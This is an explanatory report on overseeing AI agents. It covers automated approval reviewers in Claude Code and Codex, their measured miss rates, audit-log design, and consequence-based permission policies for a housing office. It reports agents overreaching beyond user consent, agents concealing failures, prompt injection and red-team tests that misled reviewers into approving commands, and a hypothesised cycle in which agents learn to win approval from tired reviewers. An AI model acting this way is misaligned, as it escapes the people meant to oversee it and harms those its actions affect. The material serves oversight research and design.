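The reviewer works in two stages. The first gives an immediate yes or no, and Anthropic has set it to block uncertain cases. If the first stage flags an action, the second reasons through the same information before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' work, 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

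| Result | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only overturn a block, so it lets through more harmful actions as well as more harmless ones. This tradeoff is understandable, because a reviewer that stopped one harmless action in 12 would probably have led many users to go back to running Claude Code with no checks.

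The 17% figure represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample came only from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so it leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. The reviewing model has also changed since March, so these figures are a better guide to the kinds of mistakes to expect than to today's rate.

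In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the reviewer took this as consent to a force-push. In other misses, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that one approval as covering later actions too. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

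A model can often work out from a command that it would destroy something, but the user is the one who knows whether they meant to allow that. An approval prompt lets the user answer. An automated reviewer has to infer the answer, which is an awkward weakness in a substitute for human approval. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so a user who gave a vague instruction may never get the chance to explain it.

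### Outside tests

Auto mode's miss rate depends heavily on the test. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 requests that were deliberately unclear about which items the agent could change. Auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of the unauthorised actions. Some of these were file edits that skip review, but the reviewer also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it checked and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

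Ji and colleagues caution that their results aren't comparable with the 17%, because they deliberately made the test hard by placing permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Still, people at work make ambiguous requests, and most of Anthropic's own misses also involved unclear consent.

*Shall We Approve?* compares auto mode with no approval. On one set of tasks, harm occurred in 14.8% of runs with auto mode and 19.7% without it. On a second set, in which the text of a command gave no sign of its harmful effects, the rates were 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% without it. When the researchers replaced auto mode's reviewer with one that also saw a report of each command's effects, harm fell to 10.0% on the first set and 6.9% on the second. They used other companies' models as both agent and reviewer, so these results are better evidence about the design than about Anthropic's product.

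Anthropic commissioned two further tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the reviewer, whose miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. The reviewer may have contributed little to that result, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

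Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists questions that developers of such reviewers still have to answer. One is what it means for a user to authorise an action, especially when an agent works for days and asking for informed consent would keep interrupting it.

### Fewer serious harms in flagged sessions

In Anthropic's August comparison of flagged sessions from ordinary use, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Anthropic drew the sessions from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Auto mode did better at every severity level the company tested.

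The comparison can't show that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose which mode to use. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode whenever a session touches live infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. Choices like this put riskier work in the manual group. The manual group may also include people whose allow-rules let most commands run without a prompt, so their sessions would reveal little about human review.

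Using a model as the grader is also a problem because it had to judge whether the user had asked for the harm, which is the judgement that auto mode's reviewer most often gets wrong. If a user asks Claude to "clean up" and both the reviewer and the grader mistake that for consent to a deletion, the grader will record the deletion as requested, and auto mode's score will look better than it should. Anthropic doesn't report checking the grades against human judgements.

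The sample also consists only of flagged sessions, so neither percentage shows how often harm occurs in ordinary use. The result does fit the company's experiment with paid testers, in which the reviewer stopped far more planted commands than people did. The two results are evidence against the idea that auto mode is more dangerous than the approval prompts most people click through. They don't show how auto mode compares with someone who reads each prompt carefully.

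### From optional preview to default

Auto mode began in March 2026 as a research preview for customers on one business plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* advised them to use it in isolated environments. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Users and administrators can still choose manual approval, which remains the default for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

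On 22 October, Anthropic announced the change most relevant to a housing office. Auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic had used its findings from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode in its other products, but it published safety figures only for Claude Code, so there is no published miss rate for a housing officer's work. An officer who sends emails and changes tenants' records also has fewer ways to undo a mistake than a programmer, who can often recover a deleted file from the project's history.

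### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox and needs approval to go beyond it, for instance to use a blocked network connection or edit a file elsewhere. With Auto-review on, a separate AI agent answers most of these requests in place of the user. According to the documentation, *Auto-review*, the feature changes only the reviewer and grants no new permissions.

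OpenAI's reviewer gets relevant tool results and the main agent's visible updates, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look up missing facts. It might therefore notice that a mailbox search was incomplete, which Anthropic's reviewer couldn't. But any hidden instructions in the tool results could also reach it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713. After four of the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts.

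A 99% approval rate is no better evidence of safety when the reviewer is a model than when it is a person. Trębacz and colleagues measured Auto-review's rate on requests that users had already approved, so it mainly shows that Auto-review rarely blocks what users would allow. To measure safety, they used invented cases, and Auto-review stopped 90.3% of those in which an agent overreached. They warn that testers misled it into approving commands, and that it cannot catch harm done inside the sandbox.

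Codex stops its current work after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer also checks the retry, and can refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users approve that kind of action.

OpenAI has been slower to make automated review the norm. Its *权限*, a Chinese version of its permissions guide, recommends starting with manual approval for most tasks. Desktop app users must turn on Auto-review in the settings before they can select it.

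### Whether delegated review is human authority

The case for counting this as human authority is that managers already delegate in a similar way. A head of housing sets rules for other staff to apply, and people still consider her in charge even though she doesn't read every letter. An organisation using auto mode can likewise list the services it trusts, block some actions and require a person's approval for others. Anthropic applies the blocks and required approvals before the reviewer model sees anything, so the model can't waive them.

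An automated reviewer also applies its policy more consistently than people do. In the experiment with paid testers, people caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions grew longer, while Anthropic found that the reviewer's catch rate stayed flat. The reviewer can keep decisions with people, such as by stopping Claude from merging a code change that no human has approved, which auto mode does by default.

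Someone who gets three questions instead of 720 also has time to read all three. The team that makes Claude Code already treats human review as a scarce resource. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) says the team aims to use as little human review time as it can without causing more incidents or having to reverse more changes.

The objection to automated reviewers is that no person judges the particular act. Meaningful authority requires someone to know what is about to happen, and nobody at OpenAI knew about the 713 approved actions before they ran. The argument about attention also holds only if the reviewer identifies the hard cases and passes them on. A person hears about actions that auto mode blocks repeatedly, but its typical mistake is to approve an action it should have blocked, and no person hears about those.

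The comparison with a head of housing is also weaker than it looks. Her staff know things that aren't in the rules, such as which tenant has just come out of hospital, and she can discipline someone who ignores them. She also wrote the rules or agreed to them. With auto mode, Anthropic supplies more than 20 default blocking rules and the instructions for interpreting consent. Customers can change the rules but not those instructions, and Anthropic points out that they can start without writing anything. An office that accepts the defaults is using a policy written by Anthropic's staff.

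The law may also require a person to review the individual case. Under the ICO's draft guidance, human involvement means that a person considers each decision before the organisation applies it, so a second model wouldn't count. If an agent decided which tenants to refer for eviction and an automated reviewer approved the referrals, the office would have to treat them as solely automated decisions and provide the safeguards. Anthropic's usage policy likewise requires a qualified person to review high-risk recommendations, and auto mode doesn't meet that requirement. These rules don't affect most of what a coding agent does, such as deleting temporary files, because those actions aren't decisions about people.

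Automated review leaves people with authority over the policy, provided they have set one, but not over individual acts. This is better than human approval for a routine command in a test project, where a programmer would probably click "approve" without reading. It is worse for a rent warning, because whether the letter is right depends on facts that the officer could check but the automated reviewer may never see.

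Anthropic also recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, and warns in its documentation against using auto mode "as a replacement for review on sensitive operations". Some customers also choose to approve messages themselves. Vorwerck reports that an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, goes back to approving each comment when Claude reviews a colleague's code. A manager at Garner Health, which has rolled out Claude Code to all 550 employees, configured auto mode not to approve emails or workplace chat messages on his behalf.

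The housing office could follow that manager's example with a rule that prompts the officer for approval every time the agent is about to send a letter or change a record's status. The agent would still search the accounts and fill in the letters without interrupting her. But someone has to add that rule, and when a new session starts in auto mode, nothing requires the office to do so before the agent sends the first letter.

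## Logs that show who decided what

Suppose the housing office adds that rule, so the agent needs the officer's approval for each letter. A few weeks later, a tenant complains that she got a warning even though she has kept to her repayment plan. The mail server's log has one line about the letter:

*3 November, 09:41:09. Account H-12 sent a message to tenant T-2291.*

H-12 is the officer's user account. The line proves that a letter went out, but the officer might have written it herself, approved the agent's draft after checking the tenant's account, or been away while the agent sent it using her login. To tell these apart, the office needs an audit log that records the decision as well as the act.

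### What one entry should contain

The table shows an invented entry for the same letter in a better log. Here the agent has its own account.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task and links | Task 31, entry 217. Follows entry 164, a mailbox search that returned 100 of 212 messages |
| Agent | Arrears agent, using its own account |
| Acting for | Officer H-12 |
| Instruction | "Help me write to the tenants who are behind," typed at 09:02 |
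| Permission | May send the standard letter to a tenant's address on file if an officer approves it. The head of housing set this rule on 12 October |
| Tool call | Send email to T-2291 at the address on file, with the full text of the letter and a balance of £640 |
| Shown to the reviewer | The letter and the balance |
| Answer | H-12 approved at 09:41:07, four seconds after the screen appeared |
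| Result | The mail server accepted the message at 09:41:09 |
| Reversal | On 5 November, H-12 sent an apology and cancelled the countdown (entry 305) |

The log shows an investigator that the officer approved the letter very quickly, that the mailbox search left out more than half the messages, and that nothing on her screen mentioned this. Studying the screen for longer would not have revealed the repayment plan, although she might have found it by opening the mailbox. If the log had left out the search and the screen's contents, the investigator would have seen only the officer's carelessness.

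The software that runs the tool calls and displays the approval screen should write these log entries, because the agent's own account may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, and recommend checking an agent's summaries against the raw log of its actions.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes the minimum that such logs should record. Engineers from six companies, including Amazon and OpenAI, submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Every entry would record the agent, any person it acts for, the tool or data involved, the action requested and whether the system authorised it. The entry would also include the time, a number that links related entries, any risk assessment that affected the decision, and any later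 withdrawal of access.

That list covers much of the sample entry, but not the officer's instruction, what she saw or how long she took. A log could therefore meet the proposed minimum without showing whether anybody read the letter. The draft is about security, so it mainly covers whether an agent had valid access, not whether a person exercised judgement.

Another IETF draft comes closer to what the housing office needs. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue that existing logs often capture isolated events, and that auditing an agent requires linking what the user intended, what they delegated, what the system authorised and what the agent did. They also treat authorisation as changing over time. If the officer approves a batch at 09:41 and withdraws her approval at 09:45, the log has to show which letters went out in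 between.

### Identifying the agent and the person behind it

The mail server can record the agent and the officer separately only if the agent's request identifies both. Under Kasselman and colleagues' proposal, the agent presents an OAuth token with one field for the agent's identity and another for the person it represents. The mail server has to use both when authorizing the request, so it can also log both.

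If the only evidence of an approval is a note from the software running the agent, a fault in that software could record an approval that nobody gave. Kasselman and colleagues therefore say that a click on the agent's screen isn't sufficient authorisation. A separate server has to confirm the approval, for example by sending a request to the officer's phone, and then issue the permission. The office would then have a record of her answer from a system the agent doesn't control. But the draft concedes that the existing method for doing this fits poorly when an agent needs confirmation partway through a task.

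Delegation makes the record harder to follow. Suppose one agent selects the tenants, a second writes the letters and a third sends them. The third agent's log might show only that the second asked it to send a message. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain, including the authority each agent received and the actions that resulted. A short-lived "transaction token" can accompany a request between the services that handle it, with a unique number and the details of that one transaction. The housing office could similarly put the task number on every log entry, along with the number of the entry that led to it.

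Existing products don't consistently log who decided what. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) explains that current standards provide some of the parts needed, but no common way to represent who is acting for whom across systems. If the mail server and the tenant database use different formats, someone may have to match their records by hand.

In a concept paper on the US standards institute's plans, Booth and colleagues ask how to tie an agent's actions to a human authorisation so that nobody can later deny either. They also ask whether an agent should have a fixed identity or a new one for each task. A new identity for each task limits what an attacker can do with a stolen credential, but the log must then record which agent and settings each identity belonged to.

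Much of this work is unfinished. An IETF working group adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft and has replaced it with its own version. According to a related draft on the IETF's site, the original left the format of the evidence to whoever builds the system. There is more agreement on the aims. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes traceable identity and auditability among its ten principles for managing agents. In the report, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) caution that some of the principles are much easier to put into practice than others.

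### Showing that nobody has changed the log

A log is weak evidence if the people it might embarrass can edit it. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* explains that ordinary software can easily record an agent's tool calls, but that it is hard to prove to a regulator six months later that nobody has modified the record.

One common solution is to chain the entries together. When the software writes entry 217, it calculates a short code from the entry's contents and the code for entry 216. The code for entry 218 uses the code for 217 in the same way. If someone later changes "four seconds" to "four minutes" in entry 217, its code no longer matches, and neither do the codes after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every code, so the office should regularly send the latest one to an outside organisation. Kuehlewind and Birkholz would use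 a similar outside record so that nobody can later deny that an entry existed.

This makes tampering visible but doesn't prevent it. It also can't detect events the software never recorded, or entries that were false from the start. Because nobody can edit an old entry undetected, the office has to record the apology of 5 November as a new entry linked to the original.

### What the law requires

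From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and significant changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on sale, and check how it operates in use. But the Act specifies what logs must contain at minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must identify the people who verified each match. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't explicitly require the log to name a reviewer or record what they saw.

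According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use a high-risk system must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces a matching duty for suppliers. Six months could easily be too short for housing, because a tenant might first learn about a mistaken warning when the office relies on it in court a year later.

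Draft technical standards would add some of the missing detail. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, says the draft international standard on AI logging covers human interventions as well as routine operation and automated monitoring. Entries would include times and, where privacy permits, user identities. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that neither this standard nor the related European one was final.

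In its draft guidance on automated decisions, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations to "keep a record of how the human was involved in the decision". The guidance doesn't list the fields to record, but an entry containing only "approved" would provide very little evidence on any of the guidance's five criteria for meaningful involvement.

*Human review*, part of the ICO's guidance on auditing AI, recommends that organisations also log each time a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reasons, and record what reviewers considered when making final decisions. The ICO expects reviewers to have manageable caseloads and enough independence to influence senior managers. An office can check whether caseloads are manageable by recording them. If the officer had 40 letters to approve in ten minutes, the log would show that she had 15 seconds for each, however well she was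 trained.

### Measuring how well people review

The log includes the reviewer's answers and times, so an office can check it for signs that oversight is failing. Mitchell and colleagues propose several of the measures below, and tracking reversals is a natural addition.

| Measure | Possible warning sign | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The officer disagrees less often over time, or no more often when the work becomes harder | The agent has improved |
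| Time per decision | Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or complex cases take no longer than simple ones | The officer has become more skilled, or the screen is clearer |
| Requests for more information | The officer stops opening accounts, even when a mistake could lead to eviction | The screen now shows her what she needs |
| Reversals | The office later has to undo many actions that she approved | New facts emerged after she approved them |

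None of these proves much on its own, for the same reason that a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but they are more informative together. If the officer approves everything in four seconds without ever opening an account, and one approval in ten is later reversed, the office has good reason to think her review isn't working. Reversals miss any mistake that nobody notices, though, and a tenant who is afraid of the council may never complain.

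An average review time can hide the decisions that matter most. In a case study from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a recruiting manager uses a tool that scores job candidates green, amber or red. She has been trained to review every score, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated decisions. Her average review time might still look acceptable, because the long reviews of green candidates would offset the glances at red ones. An office should therefore separate its figures by outcome and look most closely at the decisions that harm someone.

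#### Planting errors

The office can learn more by planting known mistakes in letters. Mitchell and colleagues call these "canaries" and suggest that an officer who misses one could be given a break, different duties or more training. The software must stop any planted letter from reaching a tenant, even if the officer approves it.

Suppose the office plants 10 bad letters over a month and the officer stops 8 of them, along with 12 real bad letters. If the planted errors are as easy to spot as the real ones, she catches about 80% of bad letters, so there were probably about 15 real ones (12 ÷ 0.8) and she missed about 3. The office couldn't have estimated this from her refusal rate alone.

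But ten is a small sample. If she caught eight, her true catch rate could plausibly be from about 44% to 97%. Even if she had caught all ten, she might still be missing one bad letter in four. The office would get a more reliable figure by combining results from several months or several officers. It also needs to count the good letters she stops by mistake.

The choice of errors determines what the test measures. A letter with the wrong name tests whether the officer reads the screen, while a letter to a tenant whose repayment plan appears only in an email tests whether she looks beyond the screen. If she catches every wrong name but misses every repayment plan, telling her to concentrate won't help much, and the office should change what the screen shows her. A payment credited to the wrong account would test whether anyone can find that kind of mistake.

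Planted errors can also distort what they measure. If officers expect one every day, they may look harder than they would when real errors are rare, and the office will overestimate how well they check when no errors are planted. The office could plant errors less often, but it would then take longer to learn how well officers catch them.

The ICO likewise lists "mystery shopping" as an option, in which an organisation gives its reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that they make a meaningful contribution. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing the agent too, by giving it a task it can't complete, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file, to see whether it reports the problem.

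### Separating reviewers from people who benefit

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a system takes over more of the work, its human operator gets less practice and loses familiarity with the situation, so they are least prepared to intervene when intervention is most needed. At the housing office, an officer who has spent two years approving letters may no longer notice that a sudden gap after six years of full payments looks odd.

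The paper describes how this could get worse. If a developer trains an agent to win approval, and tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which reviewers would then check even less closely. Each step is plausible, but the paper presents the full cycle as a potential risk and doesn't show it happening. It is a position paper that reviews other research, much of it on earlier kinds of automation, and doesn't test its proposed measures on people supervising agents.

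Besides measurement, it proposes that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. This would prevent the agent from influencing their first judgement and leave evidence of that judgement in the log. Reviewers could also regularly do the work without AI to keep up their skills. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike some of these measures, since early evidence suggests that users tend to prefer systems that don't make them think harder.

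Mitchell and colleagues also argue that the reviewer shouldn't benefit from the output being approved, because that gives them a reason not to intervene. Our officer is in this position because she asked for the letters, wants to finish by noon, and has more work to do after each refusal. A colleague with no arrears target would find it easier to say no. They would also remove targets that reward volume, since a separate reviewer whose manager counts approvals per hour has much the same incentive to approve.

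Separating the roles has a drawback, because the officer knows her tenants and the colleague may not. The paper also calls for reviewers with the expertise to judge the work, and a small office could have nobody who is both knowledgeable and impartial. The office might reserve the second reviewer for eviction referrals and let the officer approve routine reminders herself. Separate roles, planted errors and later audits have the advantage of not depending on the first reviewer to notice that her attention has slipped.

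### The cost of recording everything

A detailed log also records personal information. The agent's mailbox search might copy a tenant's email about her hospital stay into a log that IT staff can read. The log also shows how long the officer took over each decision and when she stopped working. Mitchell and colleagues accept that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge staff performance.

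Using it that way could also ruin the measure. The paper cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to aim for it. If officers know that a four-second approval will get them into trouble, they can leave each screen open for a minute while they read something else. The times in the log will then improve without any improvement in the letters. Planted errors are harder to game, though staff may learn to recognise them or warn each other.

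The office can keep the record and make it less intrusive. Kasselman and colleagues advise logging a reference to an access token instead of the full token, because a thief who got into the log could reuse the full token. The draft standard that VDE summarises calls for rules on who can read, write or delete logs, and for storing long term only the logs needed for legal or regulatory reasons. For the hospital email, the log could record which message the agent opened and leave the text in the mailbox.

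If the entries form a chain, deleting one breaks it. The office can avoid this by storing personal details separately and putting only a code calculated from them in the chain. It can then delete the details without breaking the chain, but an investigator will no longer be able to see what the officer saw. The office therefore has to decide how long a tenant might reasonably need that evidence.

### When the log blames the wrong person

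A log can help stop an agent's next act, though not the one it records. Kasselman and colleagues want systems to share warnings and cut off an agent's access promptly when something looks wrong. If the mail server reports 12 letters in three seconds, the office's software could withdraw the agent's credential before the other 28 go out, though the first 12 tenants would still get their letters.

More troubling, an accurate log can support an unfair conclusion. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator had little control over. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

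One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel led operators to believe a valve had closed, but it was stuck open. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. A log of the operators' actions would make them look incompetent to anyone who didn't know what the panel had shown them.

The housing officer could end up in the same position. Her name is next to "approved", and the four seconds she took look bad. Her manager could use the entry to close the complaint, even though the agent's search was incomplete, the screen didn't show this, and the manager had asked for all 40 letters by noon. If the log leaves out those facts, stronger proof that she clicked will make it harder for her to dispute the blame.

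The officer may deserve some of the blame. Reviewers can be careless, and they would have little reason to check letters properly if the office always blamed the system. The log should therefore record the conditions of each approval as carefully as the approval itself, including what the officer could see, how many other letters were waiting, whether she had a deadline, and whether she could edit a letter or only accept or reject it. It should also name the people who made the earlier choices. In the sample entry, the head of housing set the rule that let the agent send letters, and an investigator should also ask who designed the approval screen.

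## Writing the rule by consequence

In the sample log entry, the head of housing set the rule that let the agent send letters. Suppose she now has to replace it. The office's stricter policy sorted work by type and failed because the agent could start a countdown to a legal referral just by updating a record. A rule based on consequences would sort actions by what happens if the agent gets them wrong.

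### Four questions about each action

The head of housing can ask the same four questions about anything the agent might do:

- Whom does it affect? An unsent draft affects nobody, while a letter affects a tenant. A wrong note may affect her months later, when an officer relies on it.
- Can the office undo it? Cancelling a countdown stops the referral, but the tenant has still read the letter.
- How far does it reach? This covers the number of people or records, and anything the action sets off automatically.
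- How much did the agent choose for itself? If an officer names the tenant and the letter, the agent has chosen very little. If she types "deal with arrears", it chooses the tenant, the step and the timing.

The first three answers determine whether the agent takes an action alone, prepares it for an officer to release, or can't do it at all. This should depend on the worst answer, because an average can mislead. An eviction claim, for example, would score well on the third question because it reaches only one household, which would improve its average.

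The fourth question matters once an action affects somebody. An agent has to choose which accounts to open, and nobody needs to approve that. But if it chooses which tenant gets a warning, the officer needs to see the evidence for that choice as well as the letter. Anthropic's automated reviewer applies a similar test, so it would block the agent that guessed which job to cancel.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from four other countries helped to write, describes an organisation that gives an agent broad access so that it can install software updates. An insider who is not on the IT team asks the agent to apply a security patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both. A draft-versus-decide rule offers little protection here, because a person made the decision and the agent carried it out. Asking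 the four questions would expose the risk, because the deletion is permanent and removes evidence that investigators may need. The guidance recommends holding any request to delete logs until a human has approved it.

### Where published guidance agrees and differs

IMDA's framework for agentic AI in Singapore, Stanford University's guide for its own community and the Australian Cyber Security Centre's joint cybersecurity guidance all treat reading as safer than changing things, and call for a person to approve the most consequential actions. The IMDA framework and the joint guidance both name reversibility as a factor. Stanford's guide instead lists actions that need confirmation: sending messages, changing permissions, publishing, deleting, deploying code and buying things. Most of these are hard to undo, so the list covers much the same actions as a test of reversibility would.

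They would all be cautious about our arrears letters. IMDA counts "sending communications" as irreversible, along with payments and permanent deletion. Stanford wants confirmation before an agent sends any message, and suggests blocking email tools unless someone needs them and has approval. Both are stricter than Microsoft's workplace guide, which allows agents to send routine reminders.

The biggest disagreement is about whether the office should use an agent for this work at all. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether they could drop a repetitive process altogether. An office that took this literally would probably keep the agent away from tenants' payment histories. IMDA allows riskier uses with stronger controls, and its case studies include recruitment and payroll. Stanford falls in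 between. It prefers read-only access and small batches, and tells people to keep sensitive data out of tools the university hasn't approved for it.

IMDA and the cybersecurity agencies also consider how likely an action is to go wrong, which the four questions leave out. A new office has no good way to estimate this for each action. The fourth question partly makes up for the omission, because an agent that makes more choices has more chances to make a bad one. IMDA likewise expects more errors with greater autonomy, but it assesses the autonomy of a whole use case. The housing office needs to know what the agent chose in a particular tool call.

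#### One company's three tiers

The closest published example to the housing office's task is an IMDA case study of Dayos, a company that uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fell into a tier where the agent and the employee resolve the request without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

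Dayos's question about feasible review is a useful addition, because an approval step doesn't protect anyone if nobody has time to do it. Its tiers also show how hard it can be to sort actions. Dayos puts access requests in the first tier, which it considers fully reversible, and permission changes in the third, but granting an access request usually means changing someone's permissions. And if the agent gives the wrong employee access to the payroll files for an hour, Dayos can withdraw the access, but the employee will still know any salaries they saw.

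None of this guidance comes with a test of whether sorting by consequence reduces harm, so it is best read as the considered judgement of people who have worked on the problem. The Dayos case study reports savings of $121,000 a year on software licences, but no error rate for any tier. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that following IMDA's framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

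### The housing office's new policy

The head of housing sorts eight actions.

| Action | Permission | Approval | Staging | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an account or search the arrears mailbox | Read-only, for tenants in arrears | None | Not needed | Records opened, and how many results the search left out |
| Draft a letter or case summary | Allow | None | Has no effect until an officer uses it | The draft and the records behind it |
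| Add a note to a tenant's record | New notes only, with no changes to old ones | None | Carries the agent's name, and an officer can withdraw it | The note and its source |
| File a tenant's email | Move, but not delete | None, on the condition explained below | An officer can move it back | Both folders, and any countdown under way |
| Send a standard reminder to everyone a fixed rule picks out | Addresses on file only, ten to a batch | An officer releases the batch and can remove names | Unsent until she releases it | The rule, the list and the names she removed |
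| Send a warning and start the 14-day countdown | Only with an approval for that exact letter | An officer approves each one with the account and recent emails open | Letter and countdown wait together, and approval lapses if the balance changes | What she saw, her answer and how long she took |
| Delete a file or record | Move to a holding folder only | A second officer approves permanent deletion | Recoverable for 90 days | The item and who approved it, in a log the agent can't edit |
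| Refer a tenant for eviction or file the claim | None | A qualified officer decides and does it herself | The agent can supply only a draft summary | Her reasons and the evidence she read |

The two kinds of letter show what the fourth question adds. Both go to tenants and can't be unsent, so an officer has to release them. But she can check ten names together for reminders, because a person wrote the rule that selects the tenants and the letter threatens nothing. She looks at each account before releasing a warning, because the consequences are worse and the agent may have judged the case itself.

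The last row requires a change to other software. The office's case system used to refer a tenant to the legal team automatically on the fourteenth day, but now it puts the tenant on an officer's list. Without that change, the agent could still cause a referral by starting the countdown, even though it has no permission to refer anyone. The officer also has to read the account and not just the agent's summary, or the decision might fail the tests in Anthropic's usage policy and the ICO's draft guidance.

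If the officer is away, everything in the approval column waits. IMDA recommends refusing an action by default when the agent can't reach its human supervisor or when no approval policy covers the action. For the housing office, any kind of action beyond the eight in the table is therefore forbidden until somebody adds a row for it.

How long an approval lasts should also depend on the consequences. In another IMDA case study, Tencent's coding agent asks for approval to edit files and to run shell commands. An approval to edit lasts for one session, but an approval to run a command can be permanent for that command or project. A command can do far more damage than an edit, so one would expect its approval to expire sooner. Tencent partly compensates by having the agent ask again when an approved command looks suspicious.

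### A borderline case: filing a tenant's reply

Under the previous policy, misfiling one reply about a repayment plan was enough to get a blameless tenant referred to the legal team. Filing an email looks like the safest kind of clerical work because it involves one message, seems to affect nobody, and an officer can move the message back in seconds.

Two sensible managers could disagree about whether this filing was reversible. One would say it was, because an officer could have moved the email at any time in those 14 days. The other would object that no officer knew it needed moving. If the rule followed the second view and required an officer to approve every filing, she could face hundreds of extra prompts, nearly all trivial.

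The head of housing decides whether an action affects a tenant by asking what would happen if nobody ever looked at it again. A misfiled boiler manual would sit in the wrong folder, but a misfiled reply could lead to a tenant losing her home, so filing the reply does affect her. The head of housing has the case system pause a case's countdown when the tenant writes in and restart it only after an officer has read the message. A filing mistake then delays the case instead of pushing it forward, so the agent can keep filing without approval even on cases that have a countdown.

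That permission depends on the pause, so the policy states the condition. If a later software update removes the pause, the agent loses its permission to file tenants' emails. One drawback is that a tenant who writes every day can hold up a justified claim until an officer catches up with the messages.

### What the officer's time can buy

An officer has to have time to follow the policy. The calculation below compares it with a policy of approving every tool call. The volumes and times are invented, but the detection rates are those of Anthropic's coding testers late in a session (5%) and early in one (17%).

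| | Approve every call | Approve by consequence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls a day | 600 | 600 | Assumption |
| Harmful calls | 6 | 6 | Assumption |
| Harmful calls that permissions rule out | 0 | 2 | Assumption |
| Harmful calls that staging makes reversible | 0 | 2 | Assumption |
| Harmful calls left for the officer to catch | 6 | 2 | Calculation |
| Approval prompts | 600 | 20 | Assumption |
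| Time per prompt | 30 seconds | 3 minutes | Assumption |
| Officer's time | 5 hours | 1 hour | Calculation |
| Detection rate | 5% | 17% | Anthropic's experiment |
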